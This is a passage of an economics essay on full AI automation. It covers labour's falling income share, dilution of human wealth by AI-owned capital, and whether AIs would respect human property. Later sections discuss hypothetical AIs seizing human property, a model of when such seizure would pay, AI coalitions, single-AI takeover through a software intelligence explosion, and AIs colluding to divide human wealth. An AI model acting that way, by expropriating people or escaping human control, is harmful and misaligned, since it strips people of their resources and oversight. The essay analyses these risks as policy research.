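Access to good investments matters too. Young companies often grow fastest while they are still private and only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Trammell and Patel report that private companies held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. They think the main reason is that more of a company's value now lies in technology and know-how. Outsiders find these hard to judge, and a company that explained them publicly could lose its advantage. Small investors can't afford to investigate, so they offer less for the shares than a large fund would, and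 the company has less reason to go public.

Small investors can still buy shares in public companies that own stakes in private ones, such as Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. AI could also make it cheaper to value a private firm or to pool many small savings. Anthropic's public offering let ordinary investors buy in directly, but founders, employees and private backers had owned the company through its earlier growth. AI will probably narrow the gap in returns for some investments and widen it for others, so this part of the argument is less certain than the part about saving.

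Entrepreneurship and wasteful heirs also break up old fortunes today. People who were never large investors can become rich by starting companies, but if the entrepreneurs are AIs that investors own, the new fortunes will go to people who already had capital. Heirs can waste their inheritance, but Trammell and Patel expect families to guard against this with trusts that stop descendants from spending too quickly. An heir who did lose everything would have almost no way to earn it back.

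The same reasoning applies to countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import equipment and make their underused workers far more productive. If production no longer depends much on workers, a country's income will depend mainly on how much capital it starts with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

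### Does labour's share have to reach zero?

Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will make substitution easier and raise the capital share. But he argues that a rising share need not reach 100 percent, since it could climb from 30 percent to 70 and stop there.

People build new machines only if the return makes up for the wait, for which Albrecht assumes 3 to 5 percent a year, and for the value the machines lose as they age. AI hardware loses value quickly because something better soon replaces it, and he thinks 30 percent a year is plausible. Investors would then need a return of about 33 percent a year to build more. The capital share can approach 100 percent while labour keeps some value only if the next machine earns that return however many machines already exist. The rapid progress that makes machines good at replacing workers also raises the return they must earn.

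In the earlier example, the capital share depends heavily on the return investors need. With an elasticity of 2, and treating one period as a year, the return on an extra unit of capital starts at 33 percent and falls towards 11 percent as capital accumulates, but never goes below it. If investors need 10 percent, they keep adding capital forever, and the capital share approaches 100 percent. If they need 15 percent, they stop once capital reaches about 33 times its starting level, and the capital share settles at 74 percent.

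At Albrecht's hurdle of 33 percent, hardly anything would be built in this example. But AI should also make machines more productive, which raises the return at every level of capital. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5 percent under full automation. An economy that doubled every month, as Hanson imagined, would easily clear Albrecht's hurdle. The disagreement is mostly about how quickly machines could build more machines, and whether they would run short of land, energy or something else. Nobody has good evidence about this yet, and Albrecht says he doesn't know how it would turn out.

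Albrecht also describes a second route to a zero labour share, in which labour and capital are perfect substitutes. Under the standard formula, a worker in this case still earns what a machine doing the same work would earn. Labour's share disappears only because machines vastly outnumber people, so this route also needs capital to keep accumulating. Albrecht's claim that labour becomes worthless however little capital there is therefore overstates what the formula implies.

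Whether the capital share stops at 75 percent or reaches 100 matters a good deal to people without property, but little to owners, who would receive most of the economy's income either way. At 75 percent, people without property can still live on wages, and a government can still tax or subsidise work. This is also why Albrecht rejects the essay's other main claim, that a global tax on capital is essentially the only way to limit inequality. He argues that while production still needs workers, investors would respond to the tax by building fewer machines, and wages would fall.

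### Concerts, football and Coca-Cola

Another objection is that people will always want some things from other people. Part of the appeal of a concert is that humans are performing, and fans pay more to watch people play chess than to watch computers that play better. Trammell calls these goods "human-intrinsic" and considers them carefully in a follow-up essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026).

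He starts with an example in which even a mild taste for human work is enough to save labour's share. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods each person has and L the amount of human work each person buys, and suppose that satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1, so people could live very well without any human work. But prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit would add. If L stays at 1, labour gets about 9 percent of all spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10. By then people have so many machine-made goods that they would hardly notice a few more, so they spend nearly all their money on human work, which is still scarce.

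Machines might be able to build other machines without human help while people still wanted human musicians. Capital could then grow very quickly even though most spending still went to workers. Economists' usual models tend to leave out this possibility because they combine all goods and services into a single quantity called output.

Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, partly because other things will stay scarce too, such as beaches, historical artifacts and patented products. Also, some goods, such as an army or a cybersecurity team, are worth having only if they are better than the other side's, so spending on machines for these purposes might never level off.

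A second reason is that a human concert takes up an evening people could spend on something else, and the alternatives will keep improving. Few people would go back to travelling by horse, even for free, because it is slow and bumpy. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people may not want a human version at any price.

The third reason is that machines will invent new products. In the example, people get tired of machine-made goods because the range of goods never changes. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same reasoning to predict that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their money on songs, but would have been wrong because people elsewhere invented cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth now because rivals kept introducing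 new drinks. Trammell also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share of income still fell as the country got richer because technology created new uses for capital.

The invention argument is persuasive about most products, but the soda comparison doesn't fully apply when people want something done by a human. A new drink can replace Coca-Cola by tasting good, but a machine that performs well still isn't human. Trammell concedes that even an enormous effort might not produce entertainment that people prefer to Lionel Messi. However, arts, entertainment and recreation currently make up only 1.1 percent of American GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent.

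Even if the objection is right, most workers may not benefit, because a few famous performers like Messi could keep labour's share high while everyone else's wages became a tiny fraction of national income. People with neither fame nor property would still depend on someone else's money. Trammell does think ordinary wages could rise in absolute terms, since people can gain from trade even when their trading partners are better at everything.

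### Labour's share in late 2026

Workers' share of income in American businesses outside farming was already at a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share had stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a November speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

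A broader measure divides employees' pay and benefits by all income earned in the country. It fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. The two figures cover different parts of the economy and treat the self-employed differently, so the gap between them doesn't mean workers lost three points in one quarter.

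Some of the decline may come from how people report their income. Economist Jared Bernstein's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* points to tax rules that encourage people to take their earnings as business income. If the owner of a small firm pays herself a lower salary and takes more profit, labour's share falls although she does the same work and receives the same money. Bernstein also estimates the percentage change in labour's share by subtracting inflation and productivity growth from pay growth. If pay rises 4 percent, prices 3 percent and output per hour 2 percent, workers are 1 percent better off, but their share falls by about 1 percent, for example from 50 percent of income to 49.5 percent.

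Still, the fall in labor's share of income since the pandemic appears under many definitions. Garga and Olivei (2026), in *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that it was spread across many industries. They tested two explanations and found signs that technology played some part, but less evidence that companies simply gained more market power. The two explanations can be hard to separate because new technology can itself give a company more market power.

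Technology in this sense covers much more than AI. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Audoly, Guerin and colleagues, 2026) compares the recent fall with earlier ones and finds them similar in how they followed the business cycle and in how much came from activity shifting between parts of the economy. Their post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, puts labour's share 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. Even if AI had caused all of that, it would explain less than a quarter of the fall from 60 percent to 52.8 percent. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

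The labour share fell sharply in the early 2000s, before AI agents existed, which weakens the Haver Analytics commentary's claim that a falling share is the "surefire marker" that businesses are adopting them. A decline would be better evidence of adoption if it were fastest in the industries that used AI most, and if workers there were losing tasks to AI.

AI could already be hurting workers even without replacing them. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on AI is crowding out other investment, especially in housing construction and manufacturing. A data centre uses a huge amount of capital but employs very few people, and the same money would employ many more if it were invested in a factory or an office building. Krugman expects slower wage growth and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

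This effect depends on companies' spending on data centres, so it could fade if the building boom ended, even if AI kept improving. Full automation would work differently, because machines would take over the work. Krugman expects AI to speed up a decline that had already lasted 25 years, but in another 2026 post he says he has become more sceptical of some extreme scenarios for capital and labour.

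## How human owners can lose their share without theft

If nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, people will do well as long as they remain the owners. But their share of capital could shrink without anyone taking their property. Suppose humans own an entire economy worth $100. Later, their property has grown to $1,000, while AIs have built up $9,000 of their own. Humans are ten times richer, but the human share of all wealth has fallen from 100 percent to 10 percent. This is dilution, a fall in the human share because other wealth grows faster.

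Beren Millidge expects human owners' shares to be diluted even in a peaceful world where everyone obeys the law. His 2024 essay, which also describes managers escaping their owners' control, gives four mechanisms for this dilution. His main example is the landed aristocracies of Europe, which dominated their societies before the Industrial Revolution but had only minor influence a century or two later.

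### New firms and missed gains

Before industrialisation, most capital was farmland. Its yields were fairly predictable, and good land wasn't enormously better than bad. Factories, canals and railways were riskier but paid much more, and the profits from one mill could pay for another. Industrialists who had started with far less than the landowners overtook them. Millidge thinks AI will also create new forms of capital, perhaps including ownership of computing power, AI systems or even minds. To keep their share, today's owners would have to sell assets they understand and buy these unfamiliar ones.

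Millidge argues that owners can't protect their share by buying a little of everything, because index funds mostly hold large, established companies, while most of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones. Even professionals can't buy a stake in every start-up in Silicon Valley. Many early industrialists borrowed enough for one factory or mine and paid for later expansion out of profits, so outsiders couldn't invest. The growing weight of private companies in the American economy suggests that ordinary investors already miss more than they used to.

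On the other hand, leading AI companies have needed huge amounts of outside money, as Anthropic's public offering showed. A company that needs so much has to give investors a stake, even if it gives them few votes. Human investors missing out would be a bigger problem if AIs could start valuable companies with hardly any equipment, because those companies would need little outside money.

The human share of wealth can fall only if AIs acquire wealth of their own. New capital and incomplete investment don't lower it by themselves. When industrialists overtook landowners, humans still owned everything, because the industrialists were people too. According to Millidge, AIs would acquire wealth because human owners can't capture all the value AIs create.

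Suppose people own all the computing power, and three AI businesses each want to rent a machine for a day. A day's rental is worth $100 to the first, $70 to the second and $40 to the third. If supplying the machines costs the owner nothing and she must charge everyone the same price, she earns the most by charging $70, which brings in $140 from two customers. The business that would have paid $100 keeps $30, which it can invest.

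To prevent this loss, the owner would have to charge each customer exactly what the machine is worth to that customer, which economists call perfect price discrimination. She would need to know every customer's prospects, and in a fast-changing economy the customers may not know them either. Competition from other owners would push her price down further. Millidge argues that feudal landlords came much closer to capturing all the value, because harvests were predictable and tenants had few alternatives. But a landowner who understood wheat farming had little idea what a factory would earn on the same land.

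This explains well why investors would miss some of the gains, but AIs get the missing $30 only if they work for themselves. If another human owns the AI business, the money goes to her. American law doesn't currently let AIs own anything, so the value that investors miss goes to founders, employees and customers.

In a forum discussion of Millidge's essay, one reader argued that people would probably keep most of the capital if they could build AIs that were fully loyal and as capable as any others. It would be as if aristocrats with half the capital had also had half of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Millidge's remedy is similar in spirit. He wants to prevent AIs from becoming independent agents that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially.

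Millidge's remaining mechanism is growth, which makes old fortunes matter less if AIs get some capital, because in a fast-growing economy most wealth is new and newcomers hold a good part of it. He says it is "essentially mathematically impossible" for existing owners to keep such an economy unless they capture 100 percent of the value. He argues that even if only 1 percent went to others, the loss would compound until the existing owners' share was negligible.

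### One percent of what?

Millidge divides time into rounds, or "economic generations", without saying how long one lasts. If AIs gain a fraction x of everything humans own in each round, and both sides' property otherwise grows at the same rate, then after n rounds

human share = (1 − x)^n

With a 1 percent leak per round, the human share halves every 69 rounds and approaches zero. Each halving takes less than six years if a round lasts a month, and more than 1,700 years if it lasts 25 years.

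But a leak from the whole stock of wealth is a strong assumption. In the computing example, the owner lost part of what her machine could have earned that day, and she still owned the machine. Suppose instead that AIs keep a fraction x of the returns on human capital, and all the returns on their own. Human wealth then grows at only (1 − x) times the rate of the whole economy. If growth compounds continuously,

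human share = (growth factor)^(−x)

where the growth factor is how many times larger total wealth has become. The results are very different:

| Part of the returns on human capital that AIs keep | Human share after 1,000-fold growth | Human wealth, compared with the start | Growth needed to halve the human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 933 times | About 10^30-fold |
| 10% | 50% | 501 times | About 1,000-fold |
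| 50% | 3% | 32 times | 4-fold |

A leak of 1 percent of returns is close to harmless, because the economy would have to double a hundred times before the human share fell by half. Millidge's argument works only if the leak comes out of the whole stock of capital, or if AIs keep a large part of the returns.

Wear and tear makes the leak somewhat more serious. Suppose machines lose 30 percent of their value each year, as Albrecht thinks plausible for AI hardware, and owners earn 10 percent after replacing what has worn out. The machines then earn 40 percent before replacement, and AIs that keep 1 percent of those earnings take 4 percent of the owners' net return. After thousandfold growth, the human share would be 76 percent, compared with 93 percent without wear and tear.

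Millidge thinks the leak would be large. He guesses that existing owners receive less than half of newly created value even in today's economy, a share that would put humans near the bottom row of the table. But he gives no data, and the newcomers who receive the rest today are people. Nobody has measured how much independent AIs would keep, since there are hardly any. Money could also flow from AIs to humans, as in Tegmark's mixed zones when AIs pay fortunes for small pieces of garden.

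### Living off capital

People also have to spend some of their wealth. Suppose they spend 3 percent of it each year, AIs reinvest everything, and both earn the same return. The ratio of AI wealth to human wealth then grows by 3 percent a year, whatever the return is. If AIs start with 1 percent of all wealth, that ratio is 1 to 99. AIs would hold half of all wealth after ln(99)/0.03 years, or about 153, and 99 percent after about 306.

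People could still be getting richer. With a return of 5 percent, human wealth would be 21 times its original size by the time the AIs caught up.

If the economy grows very fast, the result depends on whether people spend a fixed part of their wealth or of their income. At Hanson's pace of one doubling a month, spending 3 percent of wealth a year would use less than half a percent of the year's returns, and AIs would still need 153 years to catch up. But if people got used to spending half their returns, AIs would catch up in about 13 months. By then people would be 99 times as rich as at the start, so they might see little reason to cut back.

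Anton Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) lists greater patience and superior productivity as ways AIs could accumulate resources within the existing system of property. People who live off their property may also be less inclined to save. Doepke and Zilibotti's *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (2008) offers a theory of how this happened to the British landed class. In their model, parents teach children the habits that will suit their future circumstances. Craftsmen and merchants had to go without while they were young to learn a trade, so their families came to value patience and hard work. Landed families could count on their rents and taught their children to enjoy leisure, from classical music to fox hunting. These differences mattered little until industry began to reward people who saved and reinvested.

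The industrialists' grandchildren then inherited fortunes and took up leisure themselves. Doepke and Zilibotti call the extreme case, in which a dynasty collapses, the "Buddenbrooks" effect, after Thomas Mann's novel about a declining merchant family. If everyone lived on property, the whole human population might decline in the same way.

However, patience differs between classes in this model only when people can't easily borrow and lend, and financial markets are far better now than in 1780. Owners can also use trusts, or funds that reinvest automatically. People could therefore do a good deal about human impatience if they foresaw the problem.

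### A human economy beside an AI economy

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, September 2026) models this kind of future. It divides production into physical capital, which includes robots and computer hardware, and the thinking that directs it. Humans or AI software can do the thinking, but neither can produce anything without physical capital. In the model, once AI can do every essential task, thinking becomes plentiful and physical capital limits production. In the long run, nearly all income goes to physical capital, and almost none goes to human work or AI software.

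In most of the scenarios Growiec and colleagues consider, humans own the companies that sell AI services. In what they call a dual economy, AIs control the proceeds. Companies might grant AIs this authority to compete, or the AIs might take it, with or without a legal right. As long as the AIs respect human property, both humans and AIs accumulate machines. Growiec and colleagues expect the fraction of machines owned by AIs to approach 100 percent as the human economy stagnates beside a booming, increasingly self-contained AI economy. Humans would receive none of the extra growth. Inequality among them might eventually fall, since they would no longer share in the boom that made some of them much richer than others.

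The paper describes this decline but doesn't derive it from saving or investment decisions. Human work could become a tiny part of all thinking without human-owned machines becoming a tiny part of all machines. Hardware is scarce in the model, so people could rent theirs to the AIs and receive the same return as any other owner. The human economy declines if people use their machines only with human workers and simple AI tools, if they save less than the AIs, or if AIs keep part of the return.

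The period just after full automation may matter most for the human share. Growiec and colleagues note that the income of AI software could rise sharply for a time before hardware becomes the bottleneck, especially if AI can operate much of the existing machinery. AIs could use that income to buy hardware if they controlled it. If human-owned companies controlled it instead, their shareholders would become richer and AIs would have little to invest later.

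### Paying more for land and energy

Dilution does little harm to people who want things machines can make more of. It does more harm to people who want things in fixed supply, because the buyers with the most money get most of them. Suppose AIs keep 10 percent of the returns on human capital and total wealth grows a thousandfold, as in the middle row of the table. Human wealth then grows 500-fold. But if the price of land keeps pace with total wealth, the same fraction of human wealth buys only half as much land as before. If AIs keep 50 percent of the returns, it buys 3 percent as much.

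*Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, distinguishes computers and robots, which people or machines can make more of, from things they cannot reproduce, such as land, physical space, energy, raw materials and historical artifacts. Machines compete with people for some of these because they need space and a great deal of energy.

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, models this competition by treating humans and machines alike. Both supply work, and both absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until there is barely enough food to support it. In the simplest version of the model, output is

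Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1 − α)

Here T is an input in fixed supply, such as land, and α is the share of income that goes to its owners. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are how much work each human and each machine does. Machines are perfect substitutes for people, but nothing substitutes perfectly for land.

For example, if α is one half and machines raise the total amount of work a hundredfold, output rises only tenfold because the land hasn't grown. The wage falls to a tenth of what it was, and the rent on land rises tenfold. A worker who owns no land becomes much poorer in absolute terms. This doesn't happen in the standard formula for capital and labour, which leaves out land.

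The size of the effect depends heavily on α. If α is 5 percent, roughly natural resources' share of world income today, the same hundredfold increase would lower the wage by only about a fifth. But the model holds α constant. If machines can't easily replace land and energy, the share of income going to owners of land and energy would rise as the number of machines grew, much as workers' share rises when machines can't replace workers.

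The model leaves open who receives the rent. If humans own all the land, the machines earn only enough to maintain themselves. Korinek says one could describe these machines as "emancipated but broke". If machines own all the land, the humans are the ones living at subsistence. As machines keep improving, Korinek concludes, human wages and the human population fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

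- AIs have no property rights, so people keep all the rent.
- AIs have no use for any of the fixed inputs that people need.
- AIs need some product that only human work can provide.

Full automation rules out the last condition. An AI economy in space might satisfy the second, but one on Earth would almost certainly need energy. That leaves ownership, and libertarian utopia gives AIs full property rights. Even so, people might not need to own all the land, because rent on the land they kept would rise with AIs' demand for it. In the example, people who kept a tenth of the land would receive ten times as much rent from it as before.

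People would probably benefit from AIs at first, because the machines would make most goods cheaper and compete mainly for things like silicon, which hardly anyone wants for its own sake. People would start to suffer when the machines had multiplied enough to push up the price of housing, food and power. The human population could then shrink without anyone starving, as couples might have fewer children than they wanted because they couldn't afford enough space or education for more.

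Korinek's own forecast is harsher. According to Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he thinks superintelligent machines or technologically enhanced elites could push most people below subsistence unless governments act. In his model, machines buy what other machines make, so the economy works even with no people in it. Moravec, by contrast, worried that money would stop circulating because robots don't buy services such as haircuts.

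A family that keeps the home it owns doesn't have to pay the higher price of land, although property taxes could still force it out. Tenants would pay higher rents straight away. Homeowners would be tempted to sell, because AIs could earn more from the land and would offer more than any human buyer. Energy is harder to hold on to than land because people use it up, so they would need a lasting right to a supply, such as ownership of a roof with solar panels.

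The guaranteed income in Tegmark's mixed zones would also need to rise with prices. If the price of land and energy doubled every decade, a fixed income of $60,000 would buy one thirty-second as much of either after 50 years.

Korinek suggests paying everyone a regular subsistence income, steering technology in a better direction, and creating a "human reservation" where people hold restricted property rights. If people can't sell their land to AIs, they won't give it up to them as its price rises. Tegmark's human-only zones are reservations of this kind.

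### Did the aristocrats become poor?

Readers on the forum challenged Millidge's historical example. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another that many can live without working. Others replied that these heirs came from the families that had kept their wealth. England and Scotland together had only 322 peers in 1707, while France had as many as 300,000 nobles before its revolution. Most of Europe's old landowning families no longer live on rents.

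Historians writing between the 1960s and the 1990s generally agreed with Millidge that the British aristocracy had declined. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2022) recounts that they blamed its lavish habits, its contempt for commerce, its dependence on land, and the fall in farmland values from the 1870s. But they relied largely on studies of individual families and estates. For *A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018* (2023), Bond and Morton instead collected the official valuations of 3,074 hereditary peers' estates at death.

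Research described in The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* found that the decline in peers' wealth came later and was milder than older accounts suggest. Peers who inherited their titles before about 1920 show no clear decline. In today's money, the average estate was worth more than £20 million in the early twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. Even the median peer remained a millionaire throughout, and the average was high enough to keep peers in the richest 1 percent.

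Many peers seem to have already done what Millidge thinks is so difficult. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value between the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but peers' average wealth rose faster than prices over the same period. Bond and Morton infer that peers had moved much of their money out of land by then, probably into shares and other investments. They can't be sure, because the valuations don't list what each person owned.

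Peers lost a great deal of ground relative to the economy, but so did the rest of the rich. The richest 1 percent of Britons held about 70 percent of the country's wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20 percent by the early 1980s. The average fortune of new peers dropped around 1920, when the government raised the top rate of inheritance tax from 20 to 40 percent. Bond and Morton think part of the recorded fall came from peers hiding wealth from the tax. Industrialists' fortunes shrank too, so losing out to a new kind of capital can't be the main explanation for this later decline.

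The valuations leave out trusts and much family land, so they understate peers' wealth. About a quarter of the peers have no valuation, and some of those may have had too little property to need one. The records begin in 1858, long after industrialisation had started. Doepke and Zilibotti describe industrialists overtaking landowners during the nineteenth century, which could have happened without any landowner becoming poorer. The economist Peter Lindert, whom Bond and Morton cite, found that titled families and merchants both pulled away from the middle class during the Industrial Revolution.

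Britain also treated its aristocrats unusually well. The Swedish aristocracy ended up with only modest wealth, and forum readers mentioned the French royal family and China's Qing dynasty. Many old elites lost their property through revolution, conquest or land reform. These are forms of expropriation, which means taking property without the owner's consent or fair payment. Such losses are a good reason to doubt that property rights will last, but they provide little evidence about dilution.

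The British case therefore supports Millidge's claim that an owning class can lose its dominance peacefully more than it supports his explanation of how this happens. It also fits his concession that people could live far better than today while their share of the economy approached zero. He thinks a minor rich person with a country house today is probably better off than a powerful lord was several hundred years ago.

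New fortunes kept entering the peerage because rich businessmen could receive titles and marriages between aristocratic and industrial families became common. This raised the peerage's average wealth. An AI's fortune couldn't become part of the human share in this way unless people and machines merged, which Millidge hopes will happen in the very long run.

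## Would AIs respect human property to protect their own?

Dilution leaves people with a smaller share of a much larger economy, and they could live very well on that share if they kept it. But AIs that owned most of the economy could probably take the rest. Zvi thinks it would be "rather unwise" to expect today's property rights to last indefinitely into an age of superintelligence.

Hanson's human retirees would be safe only if robots kept the same law for everyone. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson gave a reason they might. He wanted courts to consistently enforce the contracts older generations use to save for retirement and leave bequests, so that these contracts became a deep part of legal practice. Later generations would then hesitate to break them, because doing so might undermine contract law in general.

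Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, develops a similar idea in much more detail. *The case for AI property rights* proposes letting AIs earn wages and own things, so that they would have something to lose in a revolt. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose similar rights but expect AIs to want to trade with people, whereas Assadi's argument also covers people whose work is worth nothing.

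### Why the strong might leave the weak alone

The argument has four premises:

1. AIs own property and want to keep it.
2. There are many AIs, and no single one could take everything and manage without the others.
3. If AIs seized the property of a weaker group, each of them would have reason to fear being the next victim.
4. AIs could not easily agree on a rule that excludes humans and nobody else, and trust it to stop there.

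If all four are true, and the fear is large compared with the value of the property, AIs would lose more than they gained by seizing what humans own, so even people whose only role was owning things would be safe.

Assadi calls secure property a focal point, a rule that many parties follow because each expects the others to follow it. American drivers, for example, keep right because everyone else does, whether or not they care about one another. On this view, property doesn't depend on affection, shared values or equal strength. Assadi adds that it isn't a human instinct either, since hunter-gatherers own little and have sometimes killed skilled hunters who refused to share. AIs could therefore respect property without having human feelings about it.

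The comparison with driving is limited because a driver who switches sides alone will crash, while a thief who robs someone helpless comes out ahead unless others react. The argument therefore depends heavily on other AIs fearing that they would be robbed next.

Assadi illustrates this fear with Alaska, where private and local property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war if Alaska resisted. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and would work and invest less. Split evenly, the property would also bring Americans in the other states only about $3,000 each, so even a little of that fear would make seizing it not worthwhile.

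In episode 48 of his podcast AXRP (February 2026), Daniel Filan questioned Assadi about the argument. He pointed out that other Americans are in much the same position as Alaskans. An AI that does valuable work is in a different position from a human who does none.

Assadi's example of what happens when property stops being secure is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy in Russia from 1918 to 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and outlawed private trade. According to the figures Assadi gave Filan, industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 percent. Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years.

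Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so the policy can't account for the whole collapse. And the Bolsheviks took from people who were producing things. A peasant who loses his surplus grain has a reason to plant less next year, but an idle shareholder who loses her shares has no production to cut. After Lenin allowed private trade again in 1921, production recovered during the 1920s even though he didn't give the landlords back their estates. This counts against Assadi's argument, because the landlords are the closest Soviet parallel to human rentiers.

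### When seizure would pay

A simple model shows how much fear the argument needs. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose people hold a fraction h of all wealth, and the AIs take it and split it in proportion to what they already own. Each AI's wealth then grows by

gain = h / (1 − h)

Let q be the fraction of its own wealth that each AI expects to lose because seizing human property weakens trust in property. An AI profits from the seizure only if it gains more than a fraction q of its wealth.

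For example, an AI might think there is a 5 percent chance that seizures will spread beyond humans, and that it would lose half its wealth if they did. Then q is 2.5 percent. If it puts the chance of their spreading at only 0.1 percent, q is 0.05 percent.

| Human share of all wealth | Gain to each AI | Does seizure pay if q is 2.5%? | Does it pay if q is 0.05%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | Yes | Yes |
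| 10% | 11% | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 1% | No | Yes |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | No | No |

In this model, dilution makes people safer, because there is less to take. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a city whose laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice. The humans there would soon be in charge, whatever the law said. This is a fair comparison for version (b), in which people own nearly everything on paper. The arrangement might last much longer if the mice owned only a small share of the city.

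But the fear can shrink faster than the human share. If people hold 1 percent of all wealth, AIs would expect to lose more than they gain by seizing it when q is 2.5 percent. When q is 0.05 percent, the gain is 20 times the expected loss. If AIs came to see humans as a separate group whose treatment had no bearing on how AIs would be treated, people could be in danger even with a very small share.

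The model also assumes that AIs would split the humans' property evenly. But a coalition of AIs with 2 percent of all wealth would become 50 percent richer if it seized the humans' 1 percent and kept it. Humans' small share of wealth doesn't protect them from such a coalition, so they would need other AIs to stop it.

### If one AI owned everything

Assadi considers three property rules that AIs might adopt in place of the current one: a single AI owns everything, only AIs with superhuman powers of coordination can own property, or only AIs can own property.

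An AI that could defeat everyone and rebuild industry by itself would have no reason to avoid alarming others. Assadi accepts that property rights would not restrain such an AI, but argues that one is unlikely to appear. For that to happen, takeoff would have to be very fast, probably through a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips.

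He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AIs do the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that better software means proportionally more research. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient. The next doubling of effort then takes half as long as the last, and progress speeds up without limit. If r is one half, the software becomes only 1.4 times as efficient, so each doubling of effort takes 1.4 times as long as the one before and progress slows down.

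Assadi estimates, from noisy evidence, a probability of about 50 percent that r has been above 1 in recent AI research. But recent progress also came from more chips and data. In a software explosion, the stock of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to produce all the data themselves, so he lowers the chance of an explosion to between 5 and 10 percent. These reasons support a lower estimate, but the size of the reduction is his own judgement.

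A slow takeoff could also end with a single owner. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that several AIs might merge, or build one successor to pursue a combination of their goals.

Assadi also expects many owners because AIs' abilities are uneven. When he last edited the essay, in January 2026, the best models could solve olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight. He expects AIs to work alongside people for a long time and become embedded in human property law before they surpass people at everything. But such gaps may close quickly. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed about half the time on some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

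A bigger problem is that American law doesn't let AIs own anything, so they are becoming part of the economy without the stake that Assadi's first premise requires.

Filan asked why anyone would pay to build an AI that could keep its wages. Assadi answered that companies could train AIs to willingly hand over their wages, or could receive a legal share of the AIs' earnings. Filan thought the first answer undermined the proposal, because a company that can make an AI give away its income can probably make it do anything else the company wants. Assadi replied that the first AIs may well be easy to align, but that the values of later ones could drift, and property rights would have to be in place before then to protect people.

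### AIs that can trust one another

Property rules help parties cooperate when they can't rely on each other's promises. If AIs could make perfectly reliable promises, they could agree to divide up human property and leave one another's alone.

Assadi doubts that AIs will become so reliable. Even fully rational parties can fail to reach a bargain if they have private information or can't bind their future selves. Some writers imagine AIs showing each other their source code, but neural networks are more like brains than like software that someone can check line by line. He finds "treaty bots" more intriguing, which are AIs that the parties to an agreement would design together to enforce it. But one party might hide a back door in the design, and a less sophisticated party might not be able to inspect it.

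*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* looks at a milder version, an arbitrator that only judges whether the parties intend to keep their word. If several AIs of similar ability built it together, each could be fairly confident that none of the others had secretly biased it. But the arbitrator would probably need far more computing power than the AIs it judged, and that power might be worth more than the agreements. Even with that much power, it might not understand the AIs. Scientists have mapped the 302 neurons of a worm and, after years of work, still can't explain most of what its nervous system does.

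The same post suggests that early AIs might be poor at making credible promises, while later ones, rebuilt to be transparent, might be much better. That improvement would make human property less safe over time, even as dilution made it less tempting to seize.

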